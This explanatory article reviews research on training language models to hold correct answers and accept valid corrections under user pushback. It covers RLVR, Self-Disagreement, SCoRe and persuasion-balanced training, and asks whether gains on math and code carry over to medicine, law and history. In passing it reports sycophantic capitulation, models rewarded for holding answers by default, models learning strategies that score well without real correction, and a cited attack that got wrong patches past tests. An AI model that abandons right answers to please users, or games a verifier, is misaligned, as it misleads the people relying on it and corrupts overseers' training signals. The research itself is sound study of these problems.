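# Does resistance to pushback learned on math and code carry over to questions without an automatic check?

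## Holding, conceding and what counts as a checkable answer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often change an answer when a user disputes it. The change may correct a mistake or abandon a right answer. Developers can train a model to tell these cases apart when a program can determine who is right, as it can for most arithmetic and much computer code. No such program exists for many of the medical, legal, historical and scientific questions people ask chatbots. Experiments can test whether a model that has learned to keep a right answer about a sum will also keep a right answer about a diagnosis, and the result depends on what "right" means in each case.

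Suppose a user asks for 17 percent of 2,350, the model answers 399.50, and the user objects that it is 409.50. One line of code can confirm that 399.50 is correct, and the same code could quickly settle a million similar disputes. Now suppose a doctor describes an intensive-care patient with a fever, a racing heart and a high white-cell count. The model answers that the patient has sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The doctor replies that the inflammation has some other cause, and no similar calculation can show who is right.

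Lopansri, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Physician agreement on the diagnosis of sepsis in the intensive care unit*, studied this choice in 249 patients at seven US hospitals. Their gold standard was a panel of three outside specialists who reviewed each case after the patient had left intensive care. At least two of the three had to agree on a verdict. The attending physician's first impression agreed with the panel at a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For respiratory infections, early and later diagnoses agreed at only 0.24 on average. A program could compare a model's answers with the panel's stored verdicts, but it would be measuring agreement with three doctors, and it could do so only because they had already judged each case.

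Pushback is a challenge of this kind from a user or another model. A model holds if it keeps its first answer and concedes if it gives that answer up, and neither term implies that the model was right to do so. Capitulation is giving up a right answer for a wrong one, and stubbornness is keeping a wrong answer when the challenge is right. These four terms describe what happens to the answer, regardless of the reply's tone. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of replies to disagreement, found that a model can apologize and grant that the user has a point while leaving its claim unchanged.

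Capitulation is one form of sycophancy, which means siding with the user at the expense of accuracy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that researchers also use the word for flattery, softened criticism and emotional comfort. Of those papers, 44 dealt with models that contradict a correct factual or logical answer to agree with a user's error. Stubbornness is not a form of sycophancy, so a developer who measures only sycophancy will miss it.

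### Four cases and a hundred disputes

What a model ought to do under pushback depends on who is right.

| Who is right | Correct action | Typical error | Disputes in the example below |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Hold | Capitulation | 60 |
| The challenger | Concede | Stubbornness | 25 |
| Neither | Drop both answers and look for another, or admit that the matter is unresolved | Settling for either one | 15 |
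| Both | Keep the answer and accept the other beside it | Treating the two as rivals | 0 |

Both sides of a dispute can be right. One may have written 1/2 and the other 0.5. The question may also be ambiguous. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models withhold a plain answer when they should, recommends that a model acknowledge the different readings and answer each. Or the choice may be finely balanced. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, which presented 67 cases of unruptured brain aneurysm to three chatbots, describes the treatment decision as one of "genuine equipoise". A verifier that accepts only an exact match to a single stored answer cannot mark both sides correct.

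When the model and the user are both wrong, conceding only replaces one wrong answer with another. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, treat this as a separate case because the answer "has to be reached rather than chosen". A similar problem arises when the user asks "are you sure?" without offering another answer, since a model that was wrong gains nothing by backing down unless it can find the right answer unaided. Leaving a right answer is also easier than finding one, because there are many wrong answers. Under the same pushback, the two small models in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) dropped right answers 41.8 and 43.1 percent of the time, but moved from a wrong answer to the right one only 12.5 and 14.0 percent of the time.

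In 100 invented disputes, split as in the table, the model is right in 60, the challenger in 25 and neither in 15. A model that always holds ends with 60 right answers, and one that always concedes ends with 25. A model that only chooses between the two positions can get at most 85 right, because both positions are wrong in the other 15.

Counting changed answers instead gives the same rate, 25 percent, for three different behaviors. The perfect judge changes 25 answers if it leaves the 15 hopeless disputes alone. A model that gives up 25 of its 60 right answers and refuses every valid correction also changes 25, and it ends with 35 right. A model that concedes at random in a quarter of the disputes ends with about 51 right.

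The score also depends on two other rates, the share of right answers the model keeps, *h*, and the share of valid challenges it accepts, *c*. In the example the score is 60*h* + 25*c*. Abbasloo and Cheng measured close equivalents of both rates on 327 questions, with 17 challengers for each question. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, ended on the right answer 53.3 percent of the time when it had been right and the challenger wrong, and 84.1 percent of the time when the roles were reversed. For Google's Gemma-2 9B the figures were 25.1 and 93.2 percent. With these rates the two models score 53 and 38, while a model that never changed its answer would score 60. If the challenger is instead right in 60 disputes and the model in 25, the same rates give 64 and 62, against 25 for a model that never changes its answer. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026)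 ask researchers to report changes toward and away from the right answer separately, because a pooled rate can change with the choice of questions alone.

The difference appears in larger models too. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026), a simulated user gave a fairly confident contrary opinion on arithmetic items. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 dropped wrong answers 51.1 percentage points more often than right ones, largely because it redid the calculation. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 dropped right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones.

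Whether a model should hold its answer also depends on what the challenger offers. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) distinguish unsupported yielding, in which a model drops a right answer although the user has supplied no new information, from rational updating, in which it corrects a wrong answer after seeing evidence. Training against unsupported yielding can impair rational updating. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, to keep right answers under pressure without evidence, its yielding on a set of fact-checking questions fell by 32.9 points, but its acceptance of good evidence fell by about 50 points.

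### From a program's verdict to a reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model using scores from a program called a verifier. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open models, introduced the term for a setup that keeps the usual reinforcement-learning objective but replaces the learned model of human preferences with a verifier. The verifier might score an answer by running tests or by matching it to a reference answer, which someone has stored as correct. Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe the common version in *Checking the Checkers*. The model writes several answers to one question, and the verifier gives each a 1 or a 0. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and adjusts the model to make above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely. If two of eight answers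 are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that group. Over training, the model produces more of whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers it accepts by mistake. To train behavior under pushback, a developer can apply the same check to the answer the model settles on after a challenge, as Abbasloo and Cheng do in a method they call Self-Disagreement.

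### Degrees of checkability

A question is checkable if a verifier can score answers to it reliably and with few enough resources to be used in training. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that help: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking a solution takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the scores contain little noise, and they can rank good solutions as well as reject bad ones. Few questions have all five. How much a score can be trusted depends largely on its source.

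At the strict end, a program runs code against tests, or a proof checker such as Lean goes through a formal proof step by step. Passing even these checks doesn't guarantee that an answer is right. Gupta and Joshi describe an attack that got patches known to be wrong past the tests in 28.5 percent of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs. Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not match what the mathematician meant to ask.

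In competition mathematics, the program usually compares an answer with a stored one that somebody has derived. Anyone can check the stored answer by repeating the derivation, so the comparison is the less reliable step. In an audit cited by Gupta and Joshi, widely used math checkers were given answers that were mathematically identical to the reference answer but written differently. The share accepted ranged from 53.8 to 95.2 percent across four configurations.

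The answer key to a medical or law exam depends on the judgment of the experts who wrote it. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) drew on 638,000 college-level exam questions in at least 48 subjects, removed the multiple-choice distractors, and had a language model judge whether each free-form answer matched the examiners' own. Two different judge models agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa above 0.88. This measures agreement on whether the answers matched, not whether the examiners were right, and nobody can check the examiners' answers by recalculating them as they could a sum. Tests of diagnosis often work the same way. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, a diagnosis is correct when it agrees with an answer key that the researchers fixed beforehand. Such keys contain errors, and a model can learn from those too.

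When a question has no answer key, a person or a model grades the answer, often against a rubric, which is a written list of what a good answer should contain. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) puts healthcare in this category because checking a reply means weighing safety and open-ended nuance, which requires expensive human reviewers or complex chains of model judges. Such grades vary by grader. Expert readers of creative writing agree at a kappa of only about 0.6, according to *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), and rubric scores in medicine still depend on the quality of the judging model. This kind of grade is a substitute label, used because no verifier exists. An answer key written by an expert falls between this case and a fully checkable answer. A program can score against it quickly and consistently, but the score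 is only as reliable as the expert's answer.

Questions within the same subject can differ in how checkable their answers are. Su and colleagues found that only 60.3 percent of the mathematics problems and 45.4 percent of the multi-subject questions in their data had a single numerical answer that a simple rule could check. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to predict human verdicts on work in seven fields, such as which software changes a project accepts. In every field, including mathematics and software, written rubrics captured something that programs missed.

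### An exam, a dose, a precedent and a war

A medical licensing exam question can be checked against an answer key because the examiners included only selected facts about the patient and wrote the case so that one option is best.

A program can only partly check a dose for a particular patient. It can multiply milligrams per kilogram by body weight, but it cannot confirm that the standard target is right given the patient's kidneys and other drugs. *Assessing physicians' agreement and the completeness of the decision aid 'arriba Diabetes'* partly illustrates this gap with a program that recommends how intensively to treat diabetes. Doctors thought the recommendation was wrong for their patient in 19 of 152 consultations. In the 13 cases where they gave their own view, eight leaned toward tighter control and five toward looser, so no simple correction to the program would have satisfied them.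 Waiting for the outcome is of limited help, because it shows only how the patient fared on the dose the doctor chose, not how they would have fared on the other dose.

A program can also check part of the question of whether a precedent controls a new case. It can confirm that the cited decision exists, that the quotation is accurate and that no higher court has overruled the decision. Whether the old facts are close enough to the new ones is a matter for lawyers to argue. A judge will eventually rule, and someone could store the ruling as an answer key, but an appeals court may reverse it, and matching the key shows only that the model predicted the court's ruling. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) calls open-ended fields like this "semi-verifiable", meaning that practitioners test answers through criticism and negotiation "rather than against a fixed standard".

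That description fits the cause of a war even better. An answer key can give the date of the first shots, but one historian may point to a system of alliances and another to a mobilization timetable without contradicting each other. Many such disputes belong in the "both" row of the table. Some answers are still wrong, such as the claim that a 1919 treaty caused a war that began in 1914.

So a question can have a right answer even without an automatic check. *CAPE* (2025), a proposal for training models against explicit policies, conflates the two by using "Is there a fact of the matter?" as its test for whether something is verifiable. By that test, Wei's example of a diet of only bison and broccoli would be verifiable, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years, and a training run needs verdicts in seconds. *CAPE* relies on the finding by Su and colleagues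 that model judges agree once they have an expert's reference answer, but for an uncheckable question that reference answer is missing.

In the sepsis dispute, the patient either had an infection or did not. If the patient had one, a model that dropped its diagnosis under pressure capitulated, even though nobody could have scored the exchange at the time. Moral questions are harder to classify, because "capitulation" and "stubbornness" only make sense if one assumes a right answer. Huang and Zhang ran their pushback on 240 moral vignettes as well as on arithmetic. Because they did not treat the vignettes' consensus labels as truth, they could report only how far each model's verdict moved.

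### What a claim of transfer has to specify

Transfer is a change in behavior on subjects or question types that were not in the training data. Anyone who claims that resistance to pushback transfers has to say what the training data contained, and "checkable questions" is too vague a description. The exam questions that Su and colleagues used include medicine and law. A model that practiced disputes on those questions and later held a correct medical answer might have learned to do so entirely from the medical questions, not the mathematical ones.

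Anyone making the claim also has to say how the experimenters established the right answers in the test. Counting how often a model gives up a right answer requires knowing which answers were right, so researchers studying uncheckable questions have to use ones that somebody has already answered, such as exam items, and keep the answers out of training. If a model holds its answers on medical exam items, that is evidence about exam questions, which are tidier than cases on a ward. If a panel of doctors supplied the answers, they are uncertain wherever the doctors disagreed. If another language model supplied them, the tested model may score well because it makes the same mistakes.

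## Training a model on disputes that a program can score

To practice handling disputes, a model needs a steady supply of them. A second model could write the objections, but if it is weak, the first model can easily dismiss them without reading closely, and if it is strong, the first model's best policy is nearly always to concede. In Self-Disagreement, Abbasloo and Cheng instead have the model write the case against its own answers. Persuasion-balanced training, an earlier method that also teaches a model both to hold its position and to concede, uses dialogues that fixed models generated beforehand.

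Each exchange has three turns. The model first answers a question, reasoning step by step. In a separate conversation, the same model then receives the question and that answer, with an instruction to dispute the strategy and the reasoning even where they look correct. It does not see the reference answer, so it cannot object only to wrong answers. Finally, the model returns to its first role, reads the objection, and must judge whether the objection's answer is correct before giving a final answer.

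A verifier checks the first answer, the ruling and the final answer against the reference. The rest is ordinary RLVR, with eight exchanges for each question. The update excludes the objection, so training doesn't reward the model for writing weak ones. Over 256,000 training exchanges, the objection gave the right answer 38 percent of the time when the first answer was wrong, and a wrong answer 57 percent of the time when the first answer was right. A model that always rejected objections, or always accepted them, would therefore not have earned a high reward.

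### What the reward pays for

For an exchange the verifier can read, the reward is

R = βc_S + 0.4c_v + c_T − 0.5cap − 0.5stub

Here c_T is 1 if the first answer is right, c_S is 1 if the final answer is right, and c_v is 1 if the ruling on the objection's answer is correct. The term cap (capitulation) is 1 if the model had the right answer and ends on a wrong one. The term stub (stubbornness) is 1 if the model was wrong, the objection was right and the model still ends on a wrong answer. Each term is otherwise 0. The multiplier β is normally 1.

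Four outcomes show how this works when one side is right and the ruling agrees with the final answer.

| Outcome | c_T | c_v | c_S | Penalty | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer held | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Right answer surrendered | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right challenge accepted | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Right challenge refused | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Keeping a right answer scores 1.9 more than giving it up, and accepting a right challenge scores 1.9 more than refusing it, so the reward does not favor firmness. Giving up a right answer still scores 0.5, because the first answer counts, but the update weights each exchange by how its reward compares with the others. If the eight exchanges split evenly among the four outcomes, the average reward is 0.95 and the weights are about +1.35, −0.42, +0.42 and −1.35, in the order of the table, so the model becomes less likely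 to give up a right answer even though doing so has a positive reward.

When the first answer and the objection are both wrong, β rises to 2. Finding the right answer then gives a reward of 2.4, while keeping the wrong one gives 0.4 if the model correctly rules that the objection is also wrong. The larger reward had little visible effect. In these disputes, Qwen3-8B reached the right answer 4.3 percent of the time after training, up from 3.5 percent before. A separate rule sets the whole reward to −0.75 if the first answer or the ruling is unreadable, so the model cannot avoid being scored on its ruling by leaving it out. Every positive term depends on the reference answer, so if that answer were wrong, a model that defended the error would receive the 2.4.

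Abbasloo and Cheng also trained Qwen3-8B on the same three-turn exchange with different rewards, using one run for each. When only the first answer was rewarded, the model ended on the right answer 60.6 percent of the time. Also rewarding the final answer raised that to 68.2 percent, and the full formula raised it to 72.2 percent. First-answer accuracy stayed between 69 and 71 percent in every version. Training on disputes therefore did little until the reward depended on the final answer.

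The penalties set the balance between rejecting valid challenges and giving up right answers. When Abbasloo and Cheng raised the stubbornness penalty from 0.5 to 2, the model accepted valid challenges 6.5 points more often and kept right answers 5.3 points less often, so the average of the two rates barely changed. A developer could use the penalty to make a model firmer or more yielding, but raising it did not make this model better at telling valid challenges from invalid ones.

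### Firmer models that refuse more corrections

The main test used the same 327 questions and 17 challengers that were used to measure the untrained models' rates. The challengers were 15 outside models, a frozen copy of the model from before training, and the model itself. The questions came from the same eight datasets as the training questions, but the models never trained on these 327.

| Model | Training | Held a right answer against a wrong challenge | Accepted a right challenge to a wrong answer |
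|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-Disagreement | 88.9% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-2 9B | None | 25.1% | 93.2% |
| Gemma-2 9B | Self-Disagreement | 89.5% | 55.4% |

Both models became much better at keeping right answers, but after training they also rejected almost half of the valid corrections. Their overall accuracy after a challenge still rose, from 63.5 to 75.8 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 52.1 to 67.4 percent for Gemma-2 9B. Part of this rise is due to the mix of disputes. In the trained Qwen3-8B's exchanges, only the model was right 41.2 percent of the time, and only the challenger was right 13.0 percent of the time.

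The untrained model could do better if challengers were right more often. Abbasloo and Cheng repeated the test with identical first answers and identical challenges for every model. Training then raised the rate at which Qwen3-8B held correct answers against mistaken challenges by 36.0 percentage points and lowered the rate at which it accepted valid challenges by 25.7 points. If those rates stayed the same, the untrained model would do better once valid challenges outnumbered mistaken ones by about 1.4 to 1. For Gemma-2 9B the break-even point would be about 2.1 to 1. In the original test, the untrained model did better in only one of the 34 pairings of a model with a challenger. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, the untrained Gemma-2 9B ended on the right answer 76.3 percent of the time and the trained one 72.3 percent.

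The gain persisted in a three-round version, in which the model wrote a new objection to its current answer in each round. After the third round, Qwen3-8B was right 72.0 percent of the time with training and 61.7 percent without it, while Gemma-2 9B was right 52.4 percent of the time with training and 21.0 percent without it. Capitulation also fell in four other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 3 12B. All six are small open models, so these results don't show how the method would affect the largest ones.

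### Situations and skill

A model can end on the right answer more often simply because its first answers have improved. To separate this from better handling of disputes, Abbasloo and Cheng sort every exchange into four situations: only the model is right, only the challenger is right, both are right, or neither is. Write π for the share of exchanges in a situation and r for how often the model ends on the right answer there. The change in overall accuracy then splits exactly into two sums over the four situations:

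Change = Σ (change in π) × (old r) + Σ (new π) × (change in r)

The first sum, called "situations", is what a model gains from facing a different mix of disputes while handling each kind as before. The second, called "skill", is what it gains from handling the same kind of dispute better.

They compared Self-Disagreement with two other training methods on the same questions. One rewards the model for a single correct answer, with no challenge. The other is SCoRe, a self-correction method for models that review their own work, introduced by Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

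| Training | Qwen3-8B: situations | Qwen3-8B: skill | Gemma-2 9B: situations | Gemma-2 9B: skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | +1.01 | −1.32 | +1.42 | −2.50 |
| SCoRe | +0.85 | −1.29 | +1.80 | +0.17 |
| Self-Disagreement | +1.26 | +11.08 | +0.54 | +14.83 |

The name "skill" overstates what the second sum measures, because a model can also raise it by refusing to change its answers. A model that gave the trained Qwen3-8B's first answers and never changed them would end on the right answer in 72.9 percent of exchanges and score about 8 points of skill, compared with the trained model's 11. The same calculation for Gemma-2 9B gives about 6 points, compared with almost 15 for the trained model. A model could therefore get most of Qwen3-8B's measured skill without reading the challenge.

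Abbasloo and Cheng got better evidence by adding a bias toward the first answer to each untrained model until it switched as rarely as its trained counterpart. They then compared the two on identical challenges from Gemini-3.8-flash and Claude-Haiku-4.5. The trained Gemma-2 9B still ended on the right answer more often, by 7.5 points against Gemini and 4.4 against Claude. For Qwen3-8B the leads were 12.4 and 8.3 points, although matching its switching rate took larger biases than the researchers had set in advance. Because the trained and untrained models switched equally often, these leads have to come from choosing better which answers to keep.

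Instructions had a smaller effect than training. Prompting the untrained Qwen3-8B to change its answer only if the opposition proved it wrong beyond doubt raised its holding rate from 53.4 to just 59.5 percent. The models' reasoning also improved somewhat with training. A jury of three frontier models graded replies from Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B before and after training. In 350 disputes where a model held its answer both times, the share of replies the jury judged poorly reasoned fell from 20.2 to 12.6 percent.

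### Why accuracy training and SCoRe gain no skill

Accuracy-only training doesn't reward a model for how it responds to a challenge, because the reward depends on one answer and the exchange ends there. It can even make the model more likely to abandon right answers. In one run on Qwen3-8B, first-answer accuracy rose from 67.6 to 71.4 percent, while the share of right answers the model gave up under challenge rose from 31.8 to 38.9 percent.

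SCoRe comes closer to a dispute because the model answers twice. Before the second attempt, the model receives a message that its solution might contain an error, with no argument or alternative answer. Kumar and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly in this setup. A model can earn the same reward on the training questions by learning to correct its first attempt or by learning to give its best answer first and not change it. In their experiments, the models drifted to the second strategy.

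They countered the drift in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second attempt and keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus proportional to the difference between their scores, so the model gets a large extra reward for correcting a wrong answer and an equally large penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this training raised the second-attempt accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash from 41.4 to 64.4 percent. The share of problems on which the model changed a right answer to a wrong one fell from 15.8 to 1.4 percent.

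By that measure, SCoRe teaches a model to keep its right answers. But when Abbasloo and Cheng trained Qwen3-8B with SCoRe, it held right answers against wrong challengers only 49.1 percent of the time, slightly less than the untrained model. Gemma-2 9B held them 28.9 percent of the time, slightly more than before training. A model trained with SCoRe practices looking for mistakes in its own work, but it never has to judge a reasoned argument for a different answer. If the retrained models did learn the restraint Gemini had shown when reviewing its own answers, that restraint didn't carry over to facing a challenger's argument, even on questions from the same datasets.

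### Law, medicine and murder mysteries in the benchmark panel

Abbasloo and Cheng then tested the models on nine public benchmarks. Four consist of mathematics or theorem problems, one tests code, and GPQA tests graduate-level science. The other three, MMLU-Redux, SuperGPQA and the MuSR murder mysteries, go furthest beyond those subjects, so they are the most relevant to medical, legal and historical questions.

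MMLU-Redux covers the widest range of subjects evenly. It takes 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a popular collection of exam questions whose subjects include professional law and virology. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts rechecked these 5,700 questions. They found errors of some kind in 57 percent of the virology questions and estimated that 6.49 percent of all MMLU questions contain an error. Some questions had the wrong stored answer, and others were unclear or had several right answers.

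*SuperGPQA* (2025) is larger and covers subjects much less evenly. Of its 26,529 graduate-level questions, 9,838 are in science and 7,892 in engineering. Medicine has 2,755, history 674 and law 656. History and law make up 5 percent of the questions, so a 10-point fall in both would lower the overall score by only half a point.

The murder mysteries in *MuSR* (Sprague, Ye and colleagues, 2023) test a looser kind of reasoning. A program chose the murderer before GPT-4 wrote each story, so each story has a known answer. The guilty suspect has a means, a motive and an opportunity, while the innocent one has two of the three and a suspicious detail that proves nothing. Readers have to infer these facts from about a thousand words of narrative, which resembles the way a historian or a juror weighs evidence. The majority vote of three people was right 94.1 percent of the time.

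The two numbers in each cell of the next table are the model's accuracy, in percent, before and after it faces its own objection.

| Benchmark | Training | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | None | 81.2 → 74.7 | 50.6 → 37.7 |
| MMLU-Redux | Accuracy only | 82.2 → 75.0 | 73.5 → 40.3 |
| MMLU-Redux | Self-Disagreement | 82.5 → 82.4 | 73.5 → 74.1 |
| SuperGPQA | None | 36.5 → 33.9 | 15.4 → 11.2 |
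| SuperGPQA | Accuracy only | 37.7 → 34.7 | 22.3 → 15.4 |
| SuperGPQA | Self-Disagreement | 38.4 → 39.4 | 22.9 → 24.5 |
| MuSR murder mysteries | None | 57.7 → 58.5 | 51.1 → 34.2 |
| MuSR murder mysteries | Accuracy only | 60.7 → 52.9 | 59.8 → 38.5 |
| MuSR murder mysteries | Self-Disagreement | 60.2 → 61.3 | 59.6 → 59.8 |

The clearest result is on MMLU-Redux. Gemma-2 9B's first answers were equally accurate after accuracy-only training and after Self-Disagreement. When the model then faced an objection it had generated itself, its accuracy fell by 33 points with accuracy-only training but did not fall with Self-Disagreement. The pattern on SuperGPQA is the same, but the effect is smaller.

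The murder mystery results are less convincing for Qwen3-8B. Each mystery has two suspects, so guessing scores 50 percent. Most of the model's small gain was already present in its first answers. Gemma-2 9B's gain is much larger, mainly because the untrained model fell well below 50 percent after its own objection.

Across all nine benchmarks, final accuracy rose from 50.0 to 55.9 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 19.9 to 37.8 percent for Gemma-2 9B. SCoRe reached 53.2 and 31.5 percent. Abbasloo and Cheng report results by benchmark, challenger and round of dispute, but not by discipline, in either the main text or the appendices. Qwen3-8B's 7.7-point gain on MMLU-Redux could therefore have come evenly from all 57 subjects, or mostly from those closest to mathematics and science.

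### A challenge without content

Some of these gains might come from the model getting used to contradiction rather than weighing arguments. Abbasloo and Cheng tested this by replacing every objection in training with the same passage. It contains criticism of the solution's rigor and a warning that "there may be a subtle oversight somewhere in the derivation", but no specific error or proposed answer. The verifier therefore always counts it as a wrong challenge, and the stubbornness penalty never applies.

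Qwen3-8B trained this way gained an average of 2.7 points across the nine benchmarks, a little under half of the full method's 5.9. The share varied by benchmark. The empty objection produced 5.5 of the 7.7 points on MMLU-Redux and 3.7 of 5.5 on SuperGPQA, but only 2.6 of 6.0 on the olympiad problems in Omni-MATH and 1.8 of 7.1 on the coding test LiveCodeBench. The share was also low on the murder mysteries, at 0.4 of 2.8 points, even though they involve neither math nor code, but results there varied widely between runs.

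On the two broad exam collections, a model that had practiced only against an objection that gave no reason got most of the benefit. This practice helps when a user pushes back without giving a reason. It is poor preparation for responding to a doctor who disputes a diagnosis by pointing to a test result, because the model has had no practice in recognizing a good objection.

Training Qwen3-8B to judge its own answer before answering again, with a reward for a correct judgment but no opposing case, raised its average to 52.4 percent. When the objections came from Qwen3-14B, a larger model in the same family, the average was 55.1 percent, no better than with Qwen3-8B's own objections. The rest of the gain requires an opposing case about the answer, but that case doesn't seem to have to come from a stronger model.

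### What the training questions already covered

The training pool was much broader than mathematics and code. It combined eight datasets: three of competition mathematics and olympiad problems, one on predicting the output of code, two of science questions, the general-knowledge collection StrategyQA, and MMLU-Pro. Of the 2,629 questions, Abbasloo and Cheng kept the 476 that the untrained model answered correctly between 5 and 60 percent of the time, so that it would give both right and wrong first answers.

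MMLU-Pro complicates any claim about new subjects because it covers 14 disciplines, including law, health and history (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024). All of its questions in those three subjects come from MMLU, and MMLU-Redux is also a sample of MMLU. Some training disputes may therefore have been about law or health, and a few may have used questions that reappeared in the test. MMLU-Pro also draws on TheoremQA, another of the nine benchmarks.

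Accuracy-only training used the same question pool, so seeing test questions early cannot by itself explain Self-Disagreement's advantage over it. But Self-Disagreement also gave the model practice in disputes about the subjects in that pool. Its good result on MMLU-Redux is therefore equally compatible with transfer from mathematics to law and with practice in disputes about law.

The test also resembled Self-Disagreement training in form, because every model had to judge the challenge before giving its final answer. Users in a chat rarely ask for that. Without this instruction, the untrained Qwen3-8B capitulated about 7 points more often.

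All the questions in the study had reference answers. Abbasloo and Cheng write that their "evidence covers only checkable answers", and they leave open whether anyone can build the same training signal where no check exists. A developer could do without that signal if training on checkable disputes also changed behavior on other questions, but the study was not designed to test this. A closer test would be to train a model only on the pool's mathematics and code questions, then measure holding and conceding separately on the pool's law, health and history questions.

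## What a model may learn from scored disputes

A verifier scores only a model's final answer, not how the model reached it. Several habits can therefore earn much the same reward on math and code, even though they would lead to quite different behavior in a dispute about a prescription or a contract.

A model trained on scored disputes may learn to work the problem again after a challenge and go with the result. It may instead learn to compare the two answers and keep whichever seems more likely, without working through either. This works well wherever the model tends to give right answers more probability than wrong ones. A model could also learn to ignore disagreement that comes without an argument, which may be what Qwen3-8B learned from practice against an objection that gave no reasons.

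The crudest habit a model may learn is to hold its answer by default. In the main test of Self-Disagreement, disputes in which only the trained Qwen3-8B was right outnumbered those in which only the challenger was right by about three to one. Under Abbasloo and Cheng's reward formula, a model that always judged correctly would average 2.16 over these two kinds of dispute. A model that always held its answer would average 1.70, nearly four-fifths as much, and one that always conceded would average 0.72.

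### A drug, a bylaw and a volcano

Three disputes show where these habits diverge. In the first, a model correctly warns against taking the antibiotic clarithromycin with simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. Clarithromycin blocks the enzyme that clears simvastatin from the body, but the user replies that plenty of patients take both. In the second, a bylaw bans vehicles from a park and the model says that bicycles may enter. The user correctly objects, citing a clause that defines a vehicle as anything on wheels that carries a person. In the third, the model dates the eruption that buried Pompeii to 24 August AD 79, the traditional reading of a letter by Pliny the Younger. The user says October and cites a charcoal inscription from the site, dated 17 October, which many archaeologists count as evidence for the later date.

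| Habit | Drug interaction | Bylaw | Date of the eruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-derive the answer | Holds, if it recalls the enzyme correctly | Concedes after rereading the text with the definition | Has little to work out, so the result depends on what it recalls about the sources |
| Keep the likelier answer | Holds, because the warning is common in print | May hold, if the everyday meaning of "vehicle" still seems likelier | Probably holds, because August is the commoner date in print |
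| Ignore disagreement without an argument | May concede, because the user gave a reason | Concedes | Concedes |
| Hold by default | Holds | Holds | Holds |

If the user had only asked "are you sure?" about the drugs, all four habits would usually have led the model to keep its answer, so telling them apart takes other tests. A model that re-derives should show its work and, on questions it can work out, get better at both keeping right answers and conceding wrong ones. If a model keeps the likelier answer, the probabilities it assigns to the two answers should predict its choice, and it should defend popular errors. To test whether a model ignores only empty disagreement, an experimenter can add an irrelevant reason to a bare challenge and see whether the model starts conceding. Holding by default is the easiest habit to detect, because the model keeps its answer as often when it is wrong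 as when it is right.

### Choosing the likelier answer

Persuasion-balanced training is the clearest case of a model learning to compare likelihoods. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models argue over trivia questions. At each turn, the researchers collected several replies from models instructed to persuade in different ways, to yield or to resist, which produced a tree of possible conversations up to four turns deep. A reply earned a point if its answer was right, plus all the points earned by the replies that followed from it, so even a bare "I disagree" could score well if it led to the right answer.

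They then paired alternative replies that gave different answers and used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make the higher-scoring reply in each pair more likely relative to the other. The balanced version used similar numbers of pairs that favored resisting and pairs that favored accepting. Two comparison versions each used only one kind of pair. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-70B on new trivia disputes. In half of them, the model could be talked out of a right answer, and in the other half it could be corrected on a wrong one.

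| Training | Ended right after starting right | Ended right after starting wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training a model only to resist pushback nearly eliminated its ability to accept corrections. It also didn't help the model keep right answers, partly because some runs produced a model that refused to answer. Balanced training improved both abilities, whereas the models in Self-Disagreement became firmer but also rejected more valid corrections.

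Stengel-Eskin and colleagues fitted a regression to the choices of the balanced Llama-3.1-8B to find out how the trained model decided. The inputs included the model's probability for each answer, how uncertain it had been, how confident each side sounded and whether the rival answer was correct. The regression predicted 96.4 percent of the choices. With only the two probabilities it still predicted 95.9 percent, and none of the other inputs was significant. High accuracy is partly to be expected, since a model generates its reply from probabilities of this kind. The more informative result is that correctness and apparent confidence added so little.

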